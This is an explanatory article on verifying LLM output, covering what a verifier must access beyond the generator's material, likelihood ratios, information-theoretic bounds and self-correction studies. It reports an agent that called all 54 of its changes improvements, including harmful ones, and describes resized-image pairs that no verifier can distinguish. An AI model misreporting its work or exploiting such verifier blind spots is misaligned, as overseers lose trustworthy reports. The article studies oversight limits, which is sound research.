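# The information boundary in verification: what a verifier must access to add new evidence

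## What is the information boundary?

Verification means deciding whether something a person or machine produced is correct, as when a teacher marks an exam or a programmer tests a colleague's code. It has become a research subject of its own with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. LLMs produce text, code and analysis faster than people can review them, and developers increasingly use other models to do the reviewing.

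The information boundary separates the information available to the generator from the information that only the verifier can access. The generator is the model, agent or person that produces the work, and the verifier is the model, program, person or combination of these that decides whether the work is correct. A verifier may have only the material the generator had, or it may also have access to something more, such as the result of running a program, a source document or a requirement that nobody gave the generator. If the verifier uses only information the generator had, its verdict may just repeat the generator's own judgment.

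### A payroll function with three defects

Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a language model that can write files and call tools) to write a function that counts the working days in a pay period. The agent has the request and the existing source files, but it cannot run code and does not have the staff handbook. The function it writes has three defects.

- The loop stops one day early. For the period from Monday 1 June to Friday 12 June 2026 it counts nine weekdays instead of ten. Anyone who reads the code closely can see the slip.
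- The function passes a date library an argument that the installed version no longer accepts, so it crashes on the first call. Nothing in the request or the source files shows which version the payroll server has.
- The company closes on Friday 5 June. Only the handbook lists this holiday, and the function counts it as a working day.

Three verifiers check the function. The first is a critic, a model that comments on faults in the work, and it has the request and the code. The second is a program run on the payroll server. The third is a member of staff consulting the handbook.

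| Defect | Rereading critic | Program run | Reader of the handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop stops a day early | Can find it by careful reading | Finds it only if a test states the right count, and only after someone repairs the crash | Finds it only by also reading the code |
| Crash with the installed library | Can suspect it but not establish it | Finds it at once | Cannot find it |
| Missing company holiday | Cannot find it | Finds it only if the test's author knew of the holiday | Finds it |

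The early stop in the loop is a difficult case because the agent already had everything it needed to avoid the mistake. A critic who spots it has used no new information but has still exposed a real error. Models that review their own answers without outside help often fail to do this, though nothing in the material prevents it. The defects can also mask one another. Once someone fixes the crash, the function returns nine for the first fortnight of June, which is correct because the lost day and the extra day cancel out. A test that compared only that total would pass.

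### One distinction under several names

"Information boundary" is not a settled term. The closest published use is in *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for agents with an appendix on "evidence and information boundaries". The paper shows that if two candidates differ only in a relation that the verifier's input leaves out, every verifier working from that input must give both the same score. Similarly, in the handbook case, a critic with only the request and the code has no basis for changing its verdict depending on whether the company closes on 5 June or stays open.

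Other writers separate the agent's own account of its work from evidence obtained elsewhere. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, call an evaluator "in-band" if it judges from what the agent presents, and "out-of-band" if it queries the outside world. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, distinguish "record" evidence, which comes from the log of the agent's tool calls, from "world" evidence, which comes from inspecting what the agent delivered. Their verifier does not pass a final result that only the record supports. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents write verifiers, uses the phrase "evidence available at judgment time", and its instructions limit each check to what that evidence can show. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of self-correction, contrast "intrinsic"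 feedback, which a model generates on its own response, with "external information" from tools, search engines, people or answer keys.

These terms are not exactly equivalent. Suppose an agent runs a test and the output is written to its log. Kamoi and colleagues count that output as external information, while Sun and colleagues count it as part of the record. Under the definition used here, it is on the generator's side of the boundary because the generator already has it. The word "verification" also varies in meaning. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, found it applied to self-critique, confidence estimation, reranking and formal proof.

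### Access, capability and independence

Access is what a verifier can read, run, query or observe. Capability is how well it reasons about what it has. Independence is whether it makes mistakes in different places from the generator. Advice to "use a better checker" can mean using the same model with a terminal (access), a more capable model (capability), or a model from another company (independence).

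Capability and independence help a critic find different errors in the payroll function. A more capable critic is more likely to notice that the loop stops early. An independent critic helps if the agent habitually leaves end dates out of a count and the critic does not. If both have the habit, they have a shared blind spot, a kind of error that the generator makes and the verifier also misses. Neither capability nor independence helps a critic find out that 5 June is a holiday.

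Park and Choi used the same judge on two tasks and varied whether it could access the facts that determined success. In the first task, an agent edited the signup pages of a web app, and a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many simulated users signed up. The judge, a stronger model than the agent, read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, but not the signup count. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had lowered signups. For example, it approved one restyled section as clean and friction-reducing, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. In the second task, anyone could check the success criteria in the files, such as exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of copy. The judge made no false acceptances. This was a pilot with three runs of six rounds in each condition, and the simulator used a formula whose weights the judge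 had no way to learn. A capable judge might guess a hidden fact more often than this one did if the fact followed a familiar pattern.

Sun and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. On 36 tasks, an agent's five attempts included both passes and failures. A verifier that could inspect the delivered environment ranked a passing attempt first or tied for first on 30 of them. The same model did so on 24 when it scored transcripts. The two verifiers also followed different procedures, so the six-task difference can't be attributed to access alone.

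Research on debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, distinguishes gaps in information from gaps in ability. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes one set-up where the debaters are stronger models than the judge, and another where all three can be the same model but only the debaters can read the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat a judge answering alone when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed on tasks without that gap. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) favours experiments in which the gap covers several capabilities, arguing that superhuman systems would surpass people in reasoning as well as knowledge.

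A reviewer can be independent in several ways. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, lists having no access to the conversation that produced the work, having no memory of earlier review rounds, not being subordinate to the generator, and being a different model. Song adds that using a different model does not guarantee uncorrelated errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) derives a floor on the share of errors that get through: if a family of critics has no signal for some errors, adding more critics from that family will not catch them. Lowering the floor requires a different kind of verifier, such as a tool, a human expert, a formal check, or a critic with independent training data. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) suggests that repeated self-critique may raise confidence without adding information.

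### Kinds of access

In a model-based check, a model reads the work, usually together with the request. The model may be a critic, a scoring model or one of a panel of voting models, and most of these have no more access than the generator had. Their comments are more useful when someone else can test them. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", something a verifier can evaluate, such as a counterexample or a failing test. By this definition, "The function returns nine for 1 to 12 June, and the calendar shows ten weekdays" is a critique, but "The loop looks wrong" is not, because it gives the verifier nothing to evaluate.

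Executable checks run a test, a compiler, a recalculation or a proof checker. Afoud and Wu call a deterministic check of this kind a "gate" and point out that a gate passes any work that is wrong in a way its condition does not test for. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise treats execution as evidence about the operations a specification covers, not the whole task. Being able to write a check is also different from being able to run it, as *VerifierBench* (2026) points out about verifiers that agents write for themselves. An engineer could test the payroll function against a stand-in for the date library, and the stand-in might accept the argument that crashes the real one.

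External feedback, such as search results, a reviewer's rating or a count of actual signups, comes from outside both the work and the machine that runs it. Kamoi and colleagues also count code execution as external feedback. It is useful to keep the two separate because a verifier has to look for them in different places. It can find out that a function crashes by running it, but it has to look outside the machine to learn about a company's holiday.

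The remaining kind is hidden context, which is information the generator did not have, such as held-back tests, a reference answer or the staff handbook. It overlaps with the other kinds, since a held-back test is also an executable check. Sometimes the generator could have been given this context too. If someone had attached the handbook to the original request, the agent might have got the holiday right, and the reader of the handbook would have had nothing to add. Kamoi and colleagues call a self-correction experiment "unfair" if only the correcting step can use a search engine, because the first attempt could have used it too. They treat code interpreters as fair, since an interpreter offers no easy way to improve a first draft directly. This exception is weaker for agents that run their own tests as they work.

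### The L0 to L5 scale

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) instead sorts verifiers by the ground truth a verdict is based on and by what a pass guarantees. The payroll cases in the last column are illustrations.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | What a pass guarantees | Payroll illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A language model's own declaration | Nothing | A critic rereads the code and approves it |
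| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The work matches the rule | A script confirms that the function returns a whole number |
| L2 | An objective source independent of the generator | The answers it checked are correct | Staff compare June's count with the handbook |
| L3 | A property in a system where a procedure can always settle the question | No case missed, for one property | A proof that the function fits a written definition of "working day" for every pair of dates |
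| L4 | A proof system for a whole domain | No case missed, across the domain | A type system that excludes a class of errors from every program it accepts |
| L5 | Universal verification | Any property at all | Impossible without restrictions |

Only a better source of truth raises the level on this scale, so improving the judge alone has no effect. Yin places a second language model at L0 with the first, as "external but not independent", on the view that all such models share an error-generating mechanism. Song treats whether a second model is independent as an empirical question, whereas Yin's scale settles it by definition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) instead uses eight tiers, with sound formal verifiers at the top and model opinion in the bottom band, below executable tests and physical measurement.

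A verifier can have a high level without accessing information beyond the information boundary. The L3 proof in the table would succeed even with the holiday missing, because the written definition omits it too, while the lower-level comparison with the handbook would catch the omission. The level also doesn't show how often a verifier is right. Yin rated the checks in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework that places model-run checks around a chatbot, as L0. But the input check stopped all 30 attempts in each of two kinds of attack, and the output check stopped none. The scale also needs more testing. Yin's classifications agreed only moderately with those of a model applying the same rules blind, and no independent human raters have tried the scale yet.

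### How much one verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio of an acceptance measures how strongly the verdict supports the work being correct. It is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct work divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong work. The second rate is called the false acceptance rate.

If 700 of 1,000 pieces of work are correct, the probability that a piece is correct before any check is 0.70. A critic that accepts 95% of the correct pieces and 80% of the wrong ones will accept 665 correct pieces and 240 wrong ones, so the probability that an accepted piece is correct is 665/905, or about 0.73. If a test instead passes 99% of the correct pieces and 10% of the wrong ones, 693 correct pieces and 30 wrong ones get through, and the probability that a passing piece is correct is about 0.96.

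The same sum is shorter in odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The starting odds are 0.70 to 0.30, or 2.33. Multiplying them by the critic's ratio of 1.19 gives 2.77, while multiplying them by the test's ratio of 9.9 instead gives 23.1. For a rejection, the ratio is the rate of rejecting correct work divided by the rate of rejecting wrong work.

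| Verifier | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Probability after acceptance | Likelihood ratio of rejection | Probability after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Test | 9.9 | 0.96 | 0.011 | 0.03 |

So this critic's approval is worth little, but its objection deserves attention: it cuts the probability of correctness nearly in half.

New evidence is an observation that should change the probability that the work is correct, given a stated body of information already held. A verdict with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not new evidence. Park and Choi's agent declared all 54 of its changes improvements, including the harmful ones, so its verdicts had a ratio of 1. The judge that could not see the signup count accepted 63% of the real improvements and 40% of the other changes, a ratio of about 1.6.

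Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, similarly require any check that counts as evidence to have a known chance of exposing a fault, whatever the model answers. In their example, a conference organiser picks one of a schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, it passes 95% of the time, while a sound schedule always passes. A pass is therefore 1.05 times as likely for a sound schedule as for a faulty one, and it raises the probability that the schedule is sound from 0.70 to 0.71.

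An overall ratio also averages over kinds of error. The critic with a ratio of 1.19 may be good at catching loops that stop early, but its ratio for the holiday on 5 June is still exactly 1. The ratio also depends on what evidence the person weighing the verdict already has. If the agent has run a deterministic test and shown the real output, rerunning it under the same conditions has a ratio of 1, however good the test is.

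## When does a verdict carry new information?

Rerunning a deterministic test adds no new information because its result already follows from what the reader has seen. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, generalizes this point to every kind of verdict and measures how much new information each one adds.

### Measuring what a verdict adds

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin has one bit of entropy before it lands. Let T stand for whether a piece of work is correct. If 700 of 1,000 pieces are correct, the entropy of T is

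H(T) = 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a verdict S,

I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)

where H(T | S) is the average uncertainty that remains after the verdict. The critic in the earlier example, which accepts most work whether it is right or wrong, removes about 0.04 of the 0.88 bits. The test, which stops most wrong work, removes about 0.65.

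Conditional mutual information, written I(T; S | K), is the same reduction for someone who already knows K. If it is above zero, the verdict can give that person new evidence. If it is zero, the verdict cannot. The chain rule connects the two measures:

I(T; K, S) = I(T; K) + I(T; S | K)

In words, the information in K and S together is the information in K alone plus whatever S adds. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to extra context given to a model. The context reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer only if it carries information about the answer that the input lacks, so context that follows entirely from the input doesn't help.

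The data processing inequality applies when each step in a chain has only the output of the step before. Suppose a fact F leaves traces in some material M, and a verifier computes a verdict S from M alone. Then

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; M)

*Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) states the general condition for the data processing inequality, which is that the last of three variables must be independent of the first once the middle one is known. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts the inequality loosely as "post-processing cannot increase information". For example, a summary of a witness statement cannot recover details of a crime that the witness left out.

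### A verdict computed from the generator's own material

Suppose a critic runs on the same model as the generator. Its verdict S depends on four things: the problem X, the answer G, the model's weights W (the numbers that hold what it learned in training), and private randomness R, the random draws that help select each word of its output. For any outside fact F,

I(F; S | X, G, W) = 0

Once X, G and W are known, only R can still change the verdict. R comes from a random number generator unrelated to F, so the remaining variation in the verdict is also unrelated to F.

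In the payroll example, F could be whether the company closes on 5 June. Ten runs of the critic on the same request and code might produce three objections to the holiday handling and seven approvals. The company's calendar doesn't affect which runs object.

Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a group of verifiers working from the same evidence cannot reach a more reliable decision than the best one that evidence allows. A single hurried reading may be much less reliable than that, so a second reading can still help.

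Whether a verdict is new also depends on who receives it. A user usually knows the problem and the answer but not what the weights contain, so the relevant quantity for the user is I(T; S | X, G). This quantity isn't conditioned on the weights W and can be well above zero. Suppose the payroll function also ignored Juneteenth, the US federal holiday on 19 June, and a critic on the same model as the generator pointed out the omission. A user who had never heard of Juneteenth would learn something. But the critic would add nothing to what the generator had, because the date was already in the model's weights from training on text about American holidays, even though the generator failed to use it.

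A critic with different weights, W′, may contain facts that the generator's weights, W, lack. Its verdict can then add information about T beyond what X, G and W provide, but at most I(T; W′ | X, G, W).

### Brilliant's bounds on self-evaluation

A model may also miss the same kinds of error that it makes. Andrew Brilliant, in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, represents these shared blind spots with a variable Z, which marks the kinds of problem where a whole family of models struggles. Brilliant assumes that once G and Z are known, the critic's score S has no further connection with correctness, so I(T; S | G, Z) = 0. The chain rule then gives

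I(T; S, Z | G) = I(T; Z | G) + I(T; S | G, Z) = I(T; Z | G)

The same quantity can also be split the other way, into I(T; S | G) plus a remainder, the information that Z adds once the score is known. Mutual information is never negative, so the remainder is at least zero and the whole is at least as large as I(T; S | G). Putting these together gives the bound:

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

The critic's score therefore reveals no more about correctness than the blind-spot variable would. Turning the score into a decision to accept or reject can only lose information, by the data processing inequality. The same argument covers k critiques with decisions A₁ to Aₖ:

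I(T; A₁, …, Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

Brilliant concludes from this that k acceptances carry no more information than one. That conclusion is stronger than the bound, which only limits the total to I(T; Z | G). If each critique is a noisy reading of Z, the first may provide a small part of that total and later ones may add more.

The assumption behind the bound is also hard to satisfy, because the bound conditions on the answer and not on the problem. The answer "408", for example, is right for 17 × 24 but wrong for 17 × 23, so the answer alone doesn't determine whether it is correct. If a critic reads the question and multiplies correctly, its verdict will be closely tied to correctness even given G and Z, so the assumption fails and the bound no longer follows. Including the whole problem in Z would restore the assumption, but I(T; Z | G) could then equal all the uncertainty about correctness,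 and the bound would rule nothing out.

Another difficulty is that the special case in which the critic supplies no information requires Z to be unrelated to correctness once the answer is known. But by the paper's definition, wrong answers are much more common inside a blind spot than outside it, so learning that a problem lies in one would normally lower confidence in the answer. Brilliant presents the results as conditional and excludes systems that use execution, retrieval or formal verification. The results best describe a critic that reacts to how convincing an answer looks and does little work on the problem.

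Brilliant's other bound needs no assumption about Z. Suppose a critic accepts at least a share 1 − ε of wrong answers. It cannot accept more than 100% of the correct ones, so the likelihood ratio of an acceptance is at most 1/(1 − ε). For a critic that accepts 99% of wrong answers, ε is 0.01 and the acceptance supplies at most

log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits

These bits measure the strength of one acceptance, whereas mutual information averages over all the verdicts a critic might give. An acceptance of this strength raises the probability of correctness from 0.700 to 0.702. An acceptance from the earlier critic provides about 0.25 bits, and a pass on the test provides about 3.3 bits.

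The bound applies only to acceptances. If this critic accepts every correct answer, it will reject three of the 1,000 pieces, all of them wrong. Its rejections are therefore conclusive, even though its acceptances add almost no evidence.

### Counting the same approval three times

Treating repeated approvals as separate evidence can make people overconfident. Each acceptance from the earlier critic multiplies the odds of correctness by 1.19, so three would raise the odds from 2.33 to 3.91 (a probability of about 0.80). This holds only if the three verdicts are independent both when the work is correct and when it is wrong. If they always agree, the first acceptance determines the other two, and the probability stays near 0.73.

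The difference between independent verdicts and verdicts that always agree grows with the number of verdicts. In Aksu's worked example, a generator is right 55% of the time, and each verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Five independent acceptances raise the probability of correctness to 0.9992. Five acceptances from verifiers that always agree would raise it only to 0.83, the same as a single acceptance.

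Most groups of critics fall somewhere between these extremes. The error floor in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* comes from a formula for such groups. A share α of all work is wrong. Of the wrong work, a share c lies in a blind spot where none of the critics has any signal. Outside the blind spot, each critic independently catches a share s of the errors. If every catch leads to a successful repair or rejection, the share of wrong work left after m critics is

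α × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ]

Adding critics shrinks (1 − s)ᵐ towards zero, so the share of wrong work cannot fall below αc.

Suppose the earlier critic has a blind spot covering 75% of wrong pieces and catches 80% of the rest. Of the 300 wrong pieces, 225 lie in the blind spot, and the critic catches 60 of the remaining 75. It accepts the other 240, which is the same 80% false acceptance rate as before. Suppose also that each critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct pieces, independently of the others.

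| Number of critics | Wrong pieces left, of 300 | Correct pieces rejected by at least one critic, of 700 | Probability that a piece accepted by all is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 35 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 226 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 225 | 281 | 0.65 |

Using three critics instead of one catches 14 more errors but also rejects 65 more correct pieces. With ten critics, a piece that all of them accept is less likely to be correct than a piece nobody has checked, because errors that none of the critics can detect always get through, while any of the ten may wrongly reject a correct piece.

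Majority voting can have a similar error floor. Aksu considers voters who share some circumstances, such as training or methods, and otherwise err independently. As the committee grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared circumstances push every member's accuracy below 50%. If they never do, the majority still converges on the right answer, though more slowly. With a correlation of 0.1 between members, the vote share in a committee of 1,000 varies about as much as it would with ten independent voters.

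### Work that looks identical to every verifier

Some limits apply to any verifier, however it reasons. For example, *Memory Is a Derivation* shows that two candidates get the same score if they look identical to the verifier. Suppose a verifier receives only a list of the people, places and events that an agent's stored memory mentions. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" and "The user moved to Boston and then found a new job" could both reduce to the same list. If the history supports only one of them, the verifier cannot tell which. The result does not apply if the verifier can also read the original sentence.

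In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for models that read images. Many of these models resize an image before processing it. Each pixel in a shrunken image is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels in the original, and the software uses whole-number weights, so some patterns of change cancel out exactly. For example, when a common method halves an image's width, changes to four adjacent columns in the proportions 1, −3, 3, −1 do not affect the result. The researchers used such patterns to draw extra marks. In one pair, the correct count was three marks for the first image and two for the second, but the resized images were identical bit for bit.

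If two images become identical after resizing, a verifier that has only the resized version must accept a given claim about either image with the same probability. When the claim is true of one image and false of the other, the verifier's average accuracy on the pair is exactly 50%. Reasoning for longer, rechecking the same input or voting over many critiques cannot change this. The researchers compared the model's scores for 18 pairs and found a difference of exactly zero in each. If one pair in ten is of this kind, no verifier limited to the resized images can average more than 95% accuracy.

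This limit applies only when the two inputs match exactly. If they differ at all, some verifier could in principle do better than chance, even if current models do not. Exact matches were also hard to produce. The researchers tried 72 patterns that cancelled only approximately, and none produced identical inputs. They did not measure how often ordinary errors arise in this way, and natural images rarely have a size that suits the method.

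Scientists face a related limit when different theories predict the same data, and a larger model cannot recover information the detector never recorded. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) note that certain combinations of cosmological parameters produce nearly identical observations, and that telling them apart takes several independent kinds of measurement.

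### Why checking helps in mathematics

Mathematics poses a serious objection to this account. Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is prime and a model answers yes. The question and the answer determine that the model is wrong, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. No uncertainty about correctness remains, so I(T; S | X, G) = 0 for every possible verdict. By this measure, a careful recalculation adds no more information than a coin flip. The measure is also zero for the payroll loop that stops a day early, because the request and the code determine that it is wrong. Yet someone who thought 8,051 was prime clearly learns something from seeing its factors.

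The measures used so far come from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. They describe an observer with unlimited computing power, who has already worked out every consequence of what they know. Real people and models have not. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal observer with a limited one. They let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. H_V(T | K) is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that any method in V achieves when it predicts T from K. H_V(T) is the lowest loss without K. The usable information in K about T is then

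I_V(K → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | K)

If V contains every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text and the public key, so the two texts carry the same Shannon information about the message's subject. But a reader who cannot break the encryption gets almost no usable information from the encrypted text and much more from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information without any new observation.

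The prime number example works the same way. Suppose a person has a minute to judge a batch of such answers, cannot factor the numbers in that time, and knows that 70% of the answers are right. After reading the questions and answers, the person still has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether each answer is right. If a "yes" is wrong, a verifier can supply the number's factors, and the person can multiply them to be certain of the error. Finding the factors takes longer than multiplying them, so the person can confirm a result they didn't have time to find. Xu and colleagues point out that modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

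Xu and colleagues say that processing can increase usable information, which they describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording, since Shannon information always obeys the inequality but usable information can violate it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. They consider programs that can model the data within a fixed running time, and choose the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The program's length is the data's "epiplexity", a measure of the structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits are the "time-bounded entropy", which the observer cannot distinguish from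 chance.

Computation can increase either quantity. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess from only the rules and its own games, and its trained weights held megabytes of information about strategy. A pseudorandom number generator expands a short random key into a long string. The string has no more Shannon entropy than the key, but it looks almost entirely random to an observer with limited computing time.

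More computation does not always produce something an observer can learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how rows of binary cells would look after 48 steps under different update rules. Three of these rules are about equally simple and take the same computation to run, but the models learned them to different degrees. They quickly mastered rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, and made no progress on predicting rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving, because its output mixed randomness with structure.

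Usable information is a better measure of a single verdict than epiplexity, because it concerns a chosen question, such as whether the work is correct. Epiplexity counts structure in the data whether or not it bears on that question, and is more helpful for understanding how a model can learn from data that another program generated.

Experiments also suggest that models can get better at checking without access to additional information when they check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained to verify solutions detected and corrected more of the errors in their own reasoning, and became better at judging another model's solutions. Some of this improvement may come from information stored in the models' weights during that training.

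### What access and computation can each reach

A verifier can therefore contribute through access, by bringing in facts that the existing material does not determine, or through computation, by working out consequences of that material that nobody has yet drawn. If everything the verifier can read is consistent with the work being either right or wrong, only more access can settle which it is. Otherwise, enough computation can settle it in principle.

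| Error | Does the existing material settle it? | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll loop stops a day early | Yes, the request and code do | Computation, such as tracing the loop by hand |
| A model calls 8,051 prime | Yes, the number does | Computation, such as finding a factor |
| Payroll function crashes with the installed library | No, the library version is missing | Access to the payroll server |
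| Payroll function omits the company holiday | No, the closing date is missing | Access to the handbook |
| A model miscounts marks that vanished in resizing | No, the resized image does not contain them | Access to the original image |

This distinction also separates formal verification from executable tests, both of which Brilliant lists among the checks that reach information outside the generator and its blind spots. A proof checker may read only a statement and a proof that the generator already has. It then contributes only computation, by applying each rule correctly. A test on the payroll server contributes both computation and new information, since it calculates a result and shows how the installed library behaves.

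A verifier that has the evidence may still fail to combine it properly. *Memory Is a Derivation* gives the example of a verifier that scores each passage of evidence separately and keeps the highest score. If a memory is supported only by two passages together, and neither scores high enough alone, the verifier will reject the memory even though it has read both. Scoring the passages together could fix this without giving the verifier access to more evidence.

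Access to the right information can sometimes save a verifier computation. A decryption key lets a reader recover the plain text without breaking the code, and an answer key lets a marker check an answer without solving the problem. But more computation can't make up for missing access in the same way. Grosso and colleagues make this point about physics, where simulations can reveal structure that was only implicit in a theory or dataset but cannot replace measurements.

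A system may be unable to identify the kind of help it needs. Cakiroglu and colleagues tested methods for deciding whether an image-reading verifier should stop, look again, reason further or obtain a higher-resolution crop. One method used the verifier's confidence, and another used a score computed from the resized image. Under the planned decision rule, both selected looking again or reasoning further on all 80 identical pairs, although neither action could help. Methods trained on the measured benefits of each action did better on these pairs. Five of the six that used the verifier's internal state selected stopping every time.

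On 1,280 ordinary benchmark items, further reasoning brought no average gain. Always obtaining a higher-resolution crop lowered the probability that the verifier assigned to the correct verdict by about two percentage points. Using the correct answers to choose the best of ten crops raised that probability by 3.5 points, so a closer view could help, but only if the system selected the right crop.

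## Can a model catch its own errors with nothing new to look at?

Self-correction without feedback means a model reviews and revises its own answer with no tool, label or outside source. In the payroll example, such a review could find the loop that stops a day early but not the missing company holiday. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how often this works in practice. When it works, the improvement comes from extra computation, a change in the model's context (the text it reads before it responds), or training on work that someone has already judged.

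### Early claims for self-refinement

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their answers by criticizing them. People often spot mistakes in a draft that they failed to avoid while writing it, and Kamoi and colleagues state a similar hypothesis about models: "recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them". *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) collects some of the groups' claims. The paper on Reflexion, a method in which a model writes comments on its failed attempts and reads them before trying again, described an "emergent property of self-reflection in LLMs". The paper on Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own response, said that a model can often "provide useful feedback and improve its own output".

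Huang, Chen and colleagues challenged this view in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They gave models two rounds of self-correction on school mathematics, common-sense questions and questions that require combining several facts, and tracked which answers changed. Without outside feedback, the models struggled to judge their own reasoning, and revising often made their answers worse.

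Kamoi and colleagues found two flaws in some of the experiments that had reported gains. The first was that the feedback drew on the correct answers, which a user would not have. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and an answer key is used to mark its wrong answers. If the model replaces each wrong answer with a random choice from the other three options, accuracy rises to about 73%, although the model has not recognized any errors itself. Kamoi and colleagues criticize Reflexion, among other methods, for using such information.

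The other flaw was a weak first prompt. If the first prompt leaves out a useful instruction that the review prompt includes, the gain may come from the instruction rather than the review. Stechly and colleagues mention improvements that other researchers could reproduce without self-critique by adding the missing general information to the first prompt.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier study had reliably shown prompted models correcting their own answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those where a model can split its answer into parts and check each one. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). They identified producing good feedback as the main difficulty.

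### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle whose solutions a program can check:

- Game of 24: combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network, using a limited number of colours, so that no two linked points match.
- Blocksworld: plan a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks.
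- Mystery Blocksworld: solve the same kind of planning problem with the familiar words disguised, so that one action is called "succumb".

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then checked it under a separate prompt. If it rejected the solution, the next request included every attempt and criticism so far. The loop ended when GPT-4 accepted a solution or after 15 rounds.

The researchers then replaced GPT-4 in the checking role with a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong solution. In some runs GPT-4 received only the feedback that its answer was wrong, and in others the feedback also included the first error. In a further set of runs GPT-4 received no feedback and answered the original request repeatedly until the program accepted an answer or the guesses ran out.

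| Percentage solved, of 100 puzzles | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no checking | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program says only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Up to 15 fresh guesses, program checks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Up to 25 fresh guesses, program checks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

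Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, while the sound verifier raised it on all four. Outside Blocksworld, guesses made without feedback did about as well as guesses made with it, so most of the gain came from guessing repeatedly and having a program that recognized a correct answer. Repeated guessing was not enough by itself, since accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that of a single answer when the researchers took the most common of 15 answers instead of checking them.

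The program had no facts that GPT-4 lacked, so all it contributed was reliable computation, which made information GPT-4 already had usable.

Graph colouring went badly because GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so the loop discarded good answers and ended on later, worse ones. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones. That gives an acceptance a likelihood ratio of 0.65, which at face value is slight evidence against the colouring. But there were only 30 acceptances, so the true ratio may well be 1, in which case the verdict was no evidence either way. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans.

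GPT-4's bad verdicts do not fully explain why its accuracy fell on Game of 24. It accepted 79% of correct expressions and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 7.6, and a verifier that good should raise accuracy over 15 independent guesses. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's critiques were often mistaken and could steer later attempts away from the right answer. They also measured its verdicts on a wider range of puzzles than the hard ones in the loop, and it may have judged the hard ones less well.

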